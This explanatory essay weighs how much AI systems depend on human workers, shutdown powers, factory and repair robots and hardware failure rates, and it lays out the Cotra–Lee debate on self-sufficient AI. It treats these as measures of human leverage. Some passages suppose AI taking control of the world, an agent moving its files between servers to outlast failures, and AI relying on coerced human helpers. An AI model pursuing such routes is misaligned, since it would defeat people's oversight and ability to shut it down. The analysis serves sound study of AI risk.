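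Businesses already have reason to worry about a shutdown. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that if a model became unavailable, companies' workflows "could be disrupted overnight". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models, while larger ones can pay for a wider range. These are predictions from companies that sell security products.

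Outages of other services give some idea of what a shutdown might be like. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that in November 2026 Representative Andy Ogles cited a worldwide failure of Microsoft's email service Outlook as a sign of how much the country depends on shared technology. A company can limit the damage from an AI provider's failure by having another provider ready, but that would not help if a government ordered all the leading models to stop.

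Governments have been reluctant to take on such powers in the first place. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of new models and says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In March the Commerce Department had withdrawn a draft rule that would have required permits for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A RAND survey of 24 American experts in early 2025, reported in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, suggested that comprehensive federal action against catastrophic AI risks was unlikely in the near term. The experts grew more sceptical over the three rounds of questions, but they answered before the incidents of 2026, which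 may have changed some minds.

The United States has been much more willing to withhold compute from Chinese companies than from its own. A restriction on China can look like a way to stay ahead, whereas switching off an American model directly hurts American users and developers. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in 2026, but they chose when to resume.

Suppliers also lose money when they refuse a customer. ASML expected about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Eastland. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got a chip restriction removed from the defence bill. A year later, after a scandal over Nvidia's links to China, lawmakers were ready to include three tougher measures. It had become politically easier to use the existing methods of controlling chips.

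## Robots in the factories and data centres behind AI

Governments can restrict AI chips because only a few companies make them, but those companies depend on a very large number of workers. People keep chip factories running, put servers together, build data centres and replace failed parts. In 2025 and 2026, several companies announced robots for this work. Some of the robots now assemble parts of servers in volume, while others are still on trial in small numbers.

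### Chips and the parts around them

In a modern chip factory, automatic carriers move silicon wafers between machines along overhead tracks, and workers rarely touch them. Technicians and engineers install and maintain the machines and investigate when too many chips come out faulty. The next stage, packaging, joins the processors to their memory and is also heavily automated. Even so, TSMC employs more than 80,000 people and ASML more than 40,000. Many of them work on future products, so continuing to make an existing chip would take fewer of them. These totals exclude people who work for the two companies' suppliers.

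An AI system needs many chips besides GPUs. Nvidia says its 40-rack Vera Rubin POD contains 1,152 GPUs and nearly 20,000 separate pieces of silicon, or about 17 for every GPU. More than 80 partner companies support the racks. A robot that assembled the finished parts would not replace the labour in those companies' factories, and self-sufficient AI in Cotra's sense would have to replace that labour too.

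Assembly is complicated too. In Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth*, chief executive Jensen Huang says that one system built around the older GB300 chip has 1.5 million parts, weighs two tons and costs $4 million. Machines solder most of the small components onto circuit boards, but people have usually fitted the larger parts and the cables. Instrumental, which sells software to electronics factories, describes such systems as a "largely manual assembly" with more than 30 trays of electronics in each rack.

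### Robots that plug in cables

The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, also called Hon Hai, says it builds 40 percent of the world's AI servers and aims for 45 percent as early as 2027, according to Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World’s A.I. Servers* (2026), so its production lines are a good place to see how much of the work robots can do.

In October 2026 Nvidia published results from robots it had developed with Foxconn to assemble GB300 test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its systems before shipping them. The robots had two difficult jobs. One was to fit a *busbar*, a metal bar that carries power, and fasten it with screws at 16 points. The other was to plug four cables into tight sockets.

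ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, reports that the robots fitted the busbar successfully more than 95 percent of the time and took 160 seconds. Nvidia's targets are 99.5 percent and 124 seconds. The robots plugged in cables successfully 90 to 95 percent of the time. Each cable took 40 seconds, so all four took 160 seconds, compared with a target of 72. Nvidia said the technology was not ready for mass use, partly because of trouble coordinating the robots' arms.

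A success rate above 90 percent still leaves a lot of work for people. If the figure for cables applies to each one separately, and failures are independent, the chance that a robot completes a whole tray is between

0.95 × 0.90^4 ≈ 62 percent and 0.95 × 0.95^4 ≈ 77 percent.

Someone would have to step in on roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the trays. If every step succeeded 99.5 percent of the time, the robot would complete 97.5 percent of trays, and one person could look after many robots.

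Nvidia chose adaptable robots because the tray design changes quickly and volumes are fairly small, so a line built for one fixed design would not pay off. World Journal's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光* reports that engineers gave the robots 3D-printed fingers that adapt to the part, force sensors, and a model that detects the orientation of a small connector even among reflective surfaces. The whole process takes the robots at most twice as long as a skilled worker, according to the newspaper. Robots that slow could still be worth using if they worked through the night.

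### Trays without cables

Nvidia and Foxconn made faster progress by removing the cables. The compute trays in Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks have no internal cables, fans or hoses. In August 2026 Nvidia said robot arms alone assembled these trays and finished one every minute, according to UDN's *輝達Vera Rubin NVL72量產機櫃亮相 鴻海組裝、出貨微軟100%自動生產*. Foxconn had assembled the first production rack and shipped it to Microsoft.

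In October, Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said in UDN's *鴻海董座劉揚偉：輝達VR平台高精密度的秘訣…AI機櫃周產達2千個* (2026) that the new design cut the time to assemble a tray from two hours to 20 minutes. This figure and the previous one can both be right if a line works on about 20 trays at once, so that each takes 20 minutes and one is finished every minute.

At that speed, a line running nonstop would make 10,080 compute trays a week, enough for 560 racks at 18 trays each. Liu says Foxconn can now build 2,000 AI racks a week, twice as many as before. Four such lines could make the compute trays for all of those racks.

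Nvidia's more specific claim covers only the compute trays, though press reports called the production line fully automated. A rack also has nine trays of network switches, and people or machines have to install all the trays, connect the cooling and test the result. Liu says Foxconn makes components in Taiwan and Vietnam, assembles circuit boards and servers at two sites in Taiwan, and can complete racks in the United States and Mexico.

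Robots can therefore take over a job without becoming as dexterous as people, if engineers can redesign the product. This means assembly gives outsiders less leverage than the slow progress with cables would suggest. But engineers have to prepare each new design for the robots, and older machines still have cables inside.

Automation also hasn't ended hiring. UDN reported in January 2026 that Foxconn's expansion in Wisconsin was expected to create 1,374 jobs over four years. If a factory halves the labour needed for each rack but doubles the number of racks it builds, it needs as many workers as before, and AI developers would still depend on just as many people.

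### The humanoid robots in Houston

Foxconn's humanoid robots have had far more publicity than its robot arms. In June 2025 Reuters reported that Foxconn and Nvidia were discussing using humanoids in a new server factory in Houston and hoped to have them there in the first quarter of 2026. According to The Star's *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025), Foxconn confirmed the plan that October and said the factory would be among the first to use humanoids running on Nvidia's GR00T N model.

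The first deployment was small and slightly late. *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026) quotes a Foxconn engineer who expected "fewer than 10" robots on one production line in mid-April. At a trade show, these robots moved parts and fastened screws. They had arms and an upper body but rolled on a wheeled base, so they didn't have to balance as a walking robot does.

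By the end of October, Foxconn had deployed more than 10 humanoid robots at its Texas facilities for internal use, a subsidiary's chairman told Reuters. Business Standard's *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble* (2026), which carried the report, adds that Foxconn has six factory buildings in Houston. In October, the company introduced two more wheeled models, one that lifts things vertically and one that bends at the waist to assemble, load and unload parts. It has not said how often the robots need help or what share of the work they do.

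Ordinary industrial robots are much more common. More than two million robots made by FANUC, ABB, Yaskawa and KUKA are installed worldwide, according to Nvidia. FANUC uses its own robots to build new ones. Most industrial robots repeat one programmed movement, and engineers have to do a lot of work to make them do anything else.

Skild AI, a robotics company backed by Nvidia, wants to remove that limit with a single model that can control many kinds of robot. In March 2026 it said its model would run robots on Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston (The Indian Express, *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*). If the model works as intended, robots that factories already own could learn new jobs. Software spreads much faster than machines, so this could reduce the need for human labour sooner than building more humanoids would.

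AI also helps people do assembly work. Foxconn uses a camera system to check that each assembly step follows the standard procedure, and Nvidia says this increased the share of products that pass inspection the first time by 3 percent. Such a system makes the factory more productive but still relies on its workers.

### Touch, practice and second attempts

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that companies were trying to teach robots manual skills from the wrong data. Many hoped that robots could learn by watching videos of people. A video shows where a hand moves but not what it feels, and people rely on thousands of touch sensors in the skin to handle objects. Brooks pointed out that AI learned to recognise speech and images from data that engineers already knew how to record well, but nobody has an equally good way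 to record touch.

The GB300 robots give some support to Brooks's argument about general dexterity. They needed force sensors and specially made fingers to plug in a few kinds of cable, and they still failed 5 to 10 percent of the time. But instead of robots with general dexterity, a factory can use many machines that each do one job, as it already does with chipmaking tools.

A robot can also learn by practising instead of watching. *ENPIRE* (2026), a research project by Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, had AI coding agents train real two-armed robots this way. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, and could choose the training method, write control programs themselves or combine the two. The robots had to push a T-shaped block into place, insert pins into holes 4 millimetres wide, seat a GPU in a socket on a circuit board,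 and cut the end off a zip tie with scissors.

The agents reached a success rate of 99 percent on tasks such as installing the GPU, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's AI agents taught robots to install GPUs into motherboards*. The agents worked alone only after people had built the robots and set up the environment for each task, so the headline's claim that they did so "without any human help" goes too far. The 99 percent also applies to tasks the robots had practised, so it does not measure how well they would do on an unfamiliar one. The project does show that an AI agent can do much of the engineering that normally makes a robot expensive to retrain, and that training goes faster with more robots and more computation.

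*ENPIRE* emphasises that a dexterous robot must be able to recover from mistakes. If a robot succeeds on 90 percent of attempts, notices every failure and can try once more, its success rate rises to

1 − 0.10² = 99 percent.

Retrying works only if the first attempt does no damage. A robot that misses a socket can try again, but one that bends the pins inside creates a repair that may be harder than the original task. In a factory, a person can set the damaged tray aside, but in an unstaffed data centre it would stay broken.

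### Building and maintaining data centres

Some construction work can also move to factories, where robots are easier to use. In October 2026 Foxconn (2026) showed a design in which partners install Vera Rubin racks in containers and do the most important testing before shipping them. Workers at the site then connect the containers to power and cooling. A construction crew still has to prepare the ground, lay the pipes and install the electrical equipment, and a utility has to build and maintain the grid connection.

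A running data centre needs technicians. Meta has tested several robots that could do part of their work, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica. The simplest is a mechanical finger that presses a computer's power button. Two robots with two arms each have spent about a year on cable work in Iowa under human supervision. In Ohio, Meta is testing an arm, mounted on a lifting platform, that can take out a component and push it back in properly, which sometimes fixes a bad connection.

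One worker told Ars Technica that robots could soon replace 80 percent of the technicians. Others complained that the robots spend far too long charging. A robot arm on an assembly line can draw power from a cable, but a repair robot needs a battery because it has to travel to whichever machine has failed. Meta's spokesperson said the country had too few skilled workers for its building boom. That shortage gives Meta a strong reason to keep developing the robots even if they are slower than people.

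Some data centres also use four-legged robots to look for problems. *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* (Jacobs) reports that Boston Dynamics charges $175,000 to $300,000 for its robot Spot, which can detect leaks, unusual noises and overheating equipment. Novva, a company in Utah, uses several at a 1.5-million-square-foot site. When a robot finds an overheating power unit, it alerts a technician, who makes the repair. The robots save staff a lot of walking, but people still do the work that keeps the servers running.

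### A data centre that nobody repairs

One way to measure how much AI systems still need technicians is to ask what would happen if they all stopped work. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in two of its AI clusters, and many of the failures required a repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Suppose the rate applies to servers, stays constant, and every failure puts a server out of action for good. If a share *f* of the working servers fails each month, the share still running after *t* months is

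(1 − f)^t.

| Time without repairs | Still running at 2% a month | Still running at 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | 95% |
| 6 months | 89% | 74% |
| 1 year | 78% | 54% |
| 2 years | 62% | 29% |
| 3 years | 48% | 16% |

An estimated 54 to 78 percent of the servers would still work after a year if power and cooling kept running. That range may be too low, because a restart fixes some faults and a server with one broken GPU can often use the others, though it may be too high for machines that wear out faster as they age.

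The share of GPUs that would still work after a year without repairs depends heavily on how much equipment each failure disables. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study in which a cluster of 3,000 GPUs ran for 56.6 hours between failures at best, or about 155 failures a year. About 95 percent of the GPUs would remain if each failure disabled one GPU, but only about 66 percent if each disabled a whole server with eight GPUs.

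Some parts are much more reliable than others. At Alibaba, only about 0.05 percent of the switches that connect servers to the network had a serious fault in a given month, or 0.6 percent a year. But a failed switch can cut off many working servers, so Alibaba connects each server to two switches. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research system, and found that GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. Newer chips can be less reliable. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, an H100 runs for less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100.

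Operators can prepare for failures by installing spare machines. *Story of Two GPUs* estimates that a large system would need 5 to 20 percent extra to cover machines waiting for repair. Without repairs, a 20 percent reserve would last about nine months at IBM's lower failure rate and three and a half months at the higher one.

A power or cooling fault could stop the data centre much sooner. A blocked pump or a failed transformer can shut down a whole hall at once, and Vera Rubin trays, which have no fans, would overheat within minutes if the coolant stopped flowing. Backup generators need fuel deliveries. If a hall had a 10 percent chance each month of a power or cooling fault that only a person could fix, its chance of lasting a year would be 0.9^12, or 28 percent, however many of its servers still worked.

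Repairs give people more leverage over large AI systems than over small ones. A training run that uses thousands of GPUs may stop whenever one fails. When Meta trained a model on 992 GPUs, it had to restart more than 105 times in about 60 days. At IBM's failure rates, a copy of Kimi K3 on three machines would have a 16 to 48 percent chance of running for a year without losing a machine. An agent that fits on one server would have a 54 to 78 percent chance, and if it can move its files to another server before or after a failure, it could keep running for years in a data centre where the servers were gradually failing.

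### How much difference repair robots could make

Routine repairs do not take many people. A data centre with 10,000 servers would have 200 to 500 failures a month at IBM's rates. If each took a technician two hours, three to six people working full time could handle them. Robots could replace this labour even if they worked slowly, but they would have to deal with many kinds of fault.

If robots could fix 80 percent of failures, the share of servers lost for good each month would fall from 2 to 5 percent to 0.4 to 1 percent. The 80 percent figure is borrowed from the Meta worker's estimate, which was about jobs, not repairs. After a year without technicians, 89 to 95 percent of the servers would still run, compared with 54 to 78 percent without robots. The remaining 20 percent of repairs would hardly matter for the first few years, so robots could greatly weaken technicians' leverage long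 before they could do everything a technician does.

The robots would need spare parts, though, and would break down themselves. A data centre with a year's stock of parts could do without deliveries for about a year, but would then depend again on the factories that make GPUs, pumps and power supplies. Meta's robots are far from this stage, since people still supervise their cable work.

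## The dispute between Cotra and Lee over AI without human labour

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR asked when AI systems might be able to run data centres and the factories, mines and power stations that supply them. She would call AI systems self-sufficient only if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every person had suddenly died.

A data centre that kept half its servers running for a year without repairs would fail this test. The AI systems would have to maintain their power supply and buildings and replace whatever wore out. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and build more power stations. They could start by making their software more efficient, so that more copies of them could run on the same hardware, but Cotra expects those gains to run out.

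The machines would also have to be in place already. If people still ran the power stations on the day they died, AI systems with the necessary skills might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed. Cotra doubts that more than a couple of years would pass between AI systems becoming able to do the work and being used for it, because AI companies and their suppliers face few consumer regulations and are already automating their own work as fast as they can.

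Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not to arrive within ten, by early 2036. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed on Twitter, and the two then debated the question in an interview with Clara Collier. In the interview, published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10 percent. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

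Lee takes the idea of AI without human labour seriously, since his estimates imply at least a 40 percent chance that it will arrive between 20 and 50 years from now. He had also said on Twitter that AI might have the necessary intelligence within ten years. He mainly doubts that there will be enough good robots for it to control.

### Are the robots' bodies or their minds the problem?

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them is not good enough, which she believes was also the main problem with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robot bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, since robots still have trouble gripping an object firmly enough to lift it without crushing it.

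One way to tell the two explanations apart is to have a person control the robot. If the robot lacks only a capable mind, it should be able to do most of what a person can. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gives examples that support Cotra. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines for surgery and underwater construction.

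Results with humanoid robots are less encouraging. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says the person steering such a robot gets no sense of touch and no feedback about force at the wrists. The operator can do little with the fingers except open and close them, and Holson guesses from videos that the robots are precise to within 1 to 3 centimetres. Some of this clumsiness comes from the controls, but today's humanoids are clearly not dexterous even when a person steers them. Brooks adds that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

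Lee therefore has the better argument about hands, but AI may not need human-like hands to be self-sufficient. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines, for example with bigger knobs. Binder suggests fixing tools directly to robot arms. Nvidia did something similar when it removed the cables from its server trays, which let robots assemble them.

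### Why working robots spread slowly

Six years before the interview, Lee visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which were boxes on wheels that carried lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, since they needed no major breakthrough. He suspects they took more engineering and human maintenance than expected, and that the profit on each delivery was small.

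Lee's other example is Waymo, whose self-driving software handled about 99 percent of situations correctly ten years earlier. Reaching 99.99 percent meant reducing failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000, and nobody could predict how long that would take. Waymo now has a working system but still needs years to build up its fleet and get permission to operate it. Lee expects a similar delay of 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot that can do what a person can and 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

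These examples are weaker evidence about chip factories than about streets. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra sums up his argument that real-world testing slows AI down because developers have to wait for failures to learn from and the public may not want to be test subjects. A factory owner can test robots behind a fence, so public reluctance matters much less. But the owner still has to wait for rare failures, and a mistake that ruins expensive equipment would make anyone cautious.

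### The cost of repairs

Lee describes a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. A robot with an elbow motor that wears out every week will not make economic sense, even if its hands are excellent.

Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. It pays for itself in 30,000 / 30 = 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it broke down every week, it would save only 168 × 30 = $5,040 between repairs. The owner would lose money whenever a repair and the lost working time cost more than that, even before paying for electricity and computation.

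Breakdowns also determine whether robots can sustain their own numbers. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, model a population of humanoids that help to build more humanoids. In the simplest version of the model, each robot adds *r* new robots a year and lasts *L* years on average. The population grows without human manufacturing only if

r × L > 1.

A robot that lasts ten years has to add just over one new robot in that time, while one that lasts a week has to add more than 52 a year. Progress on durability would therefore make Cotra's forecast more likely to come true, as much as progress on dexterity would.

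### What chip workers know

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan have *tacit knowledge*, meaning practical knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a machine from causing a particular fault.

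Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on this work before the workers disappeared, because automating it would be profitable. Cotra also replies that AI systems might become such good learners that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The training would have to happen while chipmakers and their staff were still there to cooperate, and they could slow it by refusing access. Trial and error needs no such cooperation, but it is slow in a chip factory because a wafer spends months passing through hundreds of steps, and a mistake at an early step may not show until the end. But Lee's example probably overstates the difficulty for Cotra's scenario, because Cotra expects AI systems to have been running much of the factory for years by then.

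### Would profit automate the last few percent?

Collier suggested that chipmakers had a much stronger reason to automate than a lunch-delivery company. Lee was not sure, saying that most routine work in chip factories is probably automated already and that replacing the remaining workers would save their salaries but might not produce chips much faster. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and attempts to expand production in the United States have run into a shortage of trained workers.

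That argument works for chip factories but less well for the thousands of products that they and their suppliers buy. Few companies would train a robot specially for a small job at one mine. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because developers trained them on a wide range of text, and she expects robots to learn physical tasks in a similar way.

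Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest. A simple robot fixed to the floor is cheaper than a humanoid, and it only needs someone to bring it parts. Binder's analysis gives companies another reason to stop there. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can do that task elsewhere, so production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. Binder expects someone to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

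So profit could make industry enormously larger while leaving it unable to run without people. Lee's case is stronger on this point, because a nearly automated factory earns nearly as much as a fully automated one but doesn't meet Cotra's definition.

### Smarter AI as a shortcut

Cotra's forecast also depends on AI systems becoming much more capable by improving themselves. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three stages in the automation of any industry. At *adequacy*, machines can make some progress without people, however slowly. At *parity*, removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, the industry would do better without people.

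Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories. The main remaining task would be to build enough machines for them to control.

AI systems might also find a way to do without today's robots. Cotra imagines them directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Fast self-replication already occurs in nature. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, notes that some duckweeds double their mass in under 48 hours and one bacterium doubles in under ten minutes. But these organisms don't make computer chips, and nobody knows how to design one that could.

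Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find a way to replace human labour without humanoid robots, but he thinks it might take decades. He compares the problem to building a real bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near making one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Neither side has much evidence, and Cotra says she can't give such a route a very low probability. Setbacks in humanoid robotics would therefore change her forecast less than Lee's.

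### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year. A simple illustration shows what that would mean. Suppose factories make 10,000 robots in the first year, output doubles every year and no robot ever breaks down. After *n* years, the total is

10,000 × (2^n − 1).

This reaches 100 million after about 13 years. If output triples every year, the total after n years is 10,000 × (3^n − 1) / 2, which reaches 100 million after about 9 years.

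Tripling would fit Cotra's ten years, and doubling would take slightly longer. Both are far quicker than Lee's median of 50 years, so the illustration supports Cotra if today's robots count as the start of the trend, but Lee denies that they do. If the first robot good enough to mass-produce appears in ten years, doubling would give 100 million robots about 23 years from now, which is compatible with his forecast. His own estimate of 10 to 20 years for scaling up is close to the illustration's result, so he and Cotra disagree much more about when scaling up starts than about how fast it will be.

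Breakdowns would delay a large robot workforce only slightly unless robots failed very quickly. Without breakdowns, doubling production repeatedly would put 100 million robots into service in about 13 years. If each robot lasted a year, only the latest year's output would still be working, and reaching 100 million would take about 14 years. If each lasted a week, factories would have to make 5.2 billion robots a year to keep 100 million working, and reaching that rate of production would take about 20 years.

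The starting number could also be much higher. In an interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined superintelligent AI converting the world's car factories to make robots and building a robot economy within months. If converted factories made 10 million robots in the first year and output then doubled annually, the total would pass 100 million in about three and a half years. But somebody would have to own those factories or persuade their owners to convert them, and the robots would need a working design.

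Zaccone and colleagues use a slower path, in which the number of humanoid robots grows from about 10,000 in 2025, passes 100 million around 2039 and reaches a billion in 2050. They base the shape of this path on a Morgan Stanley scenario for the United States. They stress that their path is a scenario, and it assumes that people organise the manufacturing throughout.

### How fast an automated industry could grow

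Binder estimated how fast an economy could grow if robots and chips replaced all its workers. He used American data from 2017 on what 402 industries bought from each other and what equipment they held. At the fastest possible growth rate, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

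Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories are of little use without extra workers. Binder also modelled the transition, since an economy that acquired such AI now would have hardly any robots. In this model, electricity generation would take about four years to double, but annual robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. In the doubling illustration, production first passes 10 million a year in the eleventh year. Production grows faster in Binder's model because investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

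Other estimates are more extreme. The Forethought paper calculates how quickly robots could pay for more robots and concludes that their number might double in months. In the Overcoming Bias post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that the economy could double every month or so, because factories can already produce equipment worth as much as they are within weeks or months.

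All three start from a point where AI can already replace nearly all workers, so they support Cotra on what would happen next but not on when it would start. They also assume that enough money is invested in expansion. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) points out that workers' savings finance part of the investment in automation, so automating very quickly could reduce wages and, with them, some of that funding.

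A much slower estimate comes from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025). Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers struggle with movements people find easy. In the paper's numerical example, physical work needs so much computation that machines take it over only after 92 years, compared with about 12 for cognitive work. The long delay depends on computing power growing by only about 22 percent a year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for AI chip sales since 2024, the same gap would close in

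ln(10^30 / 10^22) / ln(2.5) ≈ 20 years.

That is the earliest date Lee finds plausible. But meeting it would require computing power to grow 100-million-fold, and both the starting amount and the amount that physical work needs are guesses.

### What each of them would watch for

Cotra and Lee largely agreed on what would change their minds over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to see graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies build. She also wants to know whether anyone could make an excellent hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. If general-purpose robotics made no progress, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would watch how many robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He would conclude he was wrong if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even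 if the robots weren't very good.

Cotra and Lee differ over specialised machines. Cotra would count any automation that takes over more of the work behind AI as progress, whereas Lee expects such machines to spread with people working beside them. The robot arms that assemble Nvidia's server trays would therefore count as progress for Cotra, but they are also roughly what Lee predicted. The dozen or so humanoids at Foxconn's Texas factories are too few to count as the rapid rise he is looking for.

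### When AI directs the people it needs

Cotra proposed a weaker milestone, in which people still do physical work but AI supplies all the expertise. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. She suggested that millions of robots might do most of the physical work, with only thousands of people handling the exceptions.

Lee agreed that this could happen a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hoped people would refuse to live that way. He thought it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables and deal with problems at a particular mine in Chile, and a worker in one place can't do a job in another. When pressed, he was less sure of the number and said it might be millions or hundreds of millions.

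Estimates for human civilisation are higher still. The novelist Charles Stross guessed that maintaining current technology takes between 100 million and a billion people, according to Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, by the economist John Quiggin (2025), describes a group of about 600 million who produce their own food and manufactured goods, and most of the world's information technology. An AI population would not need most of what these people produce. But tens of millions of human workers would need farms, housing and doctors, while a few thousand could live for years on stored supplies.

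This milestone matters more to people's leverage over AI than full self-sufficiency does, because people can lose most of that leverage long before AI can do without them. If AI needed 1,000 people with the skills of TSMC's roughly 80,000 employees, one in 80 of those employees would have to cooperate, and the rest could try to stop them. If AI could direct any healthy adult instead, it would have perhaps 5 billion people to choose from and would need one in 5 million. AI agents have already found people willing to work for them.

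Refusal would be much more effective if Lee's numbers were right. AI would need the cooperation of 50 million people, or one in 100 of the same 5 billion, and they would have to live in the right places. Miners at a site with no substitute could stop production by striking, and a government could notice 50 million workers far more easily than a thousand.

Even a workforce of only a thousand specialists would have a lot of leverage if nobody could replace them, and they could organise a strike more easily than 50 million people could. They would lose that leverage once an AI could talk an untrained person through the job over an earpiece. So the tacit knowledge that Lee emphasises protects human leverage even in a world with no capable robots, and AI systems that learn it would weaken that leverage without building any machines.

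Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. She is particularly concerned about the point at which AI needs only thousands or hundreds, because a small group of willing or coerced helpers would then be enough to keep it running. She also thinks AI systems could take control of the world while still relying on people for important physical work. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production, count the workers it needs and track how that number changes.
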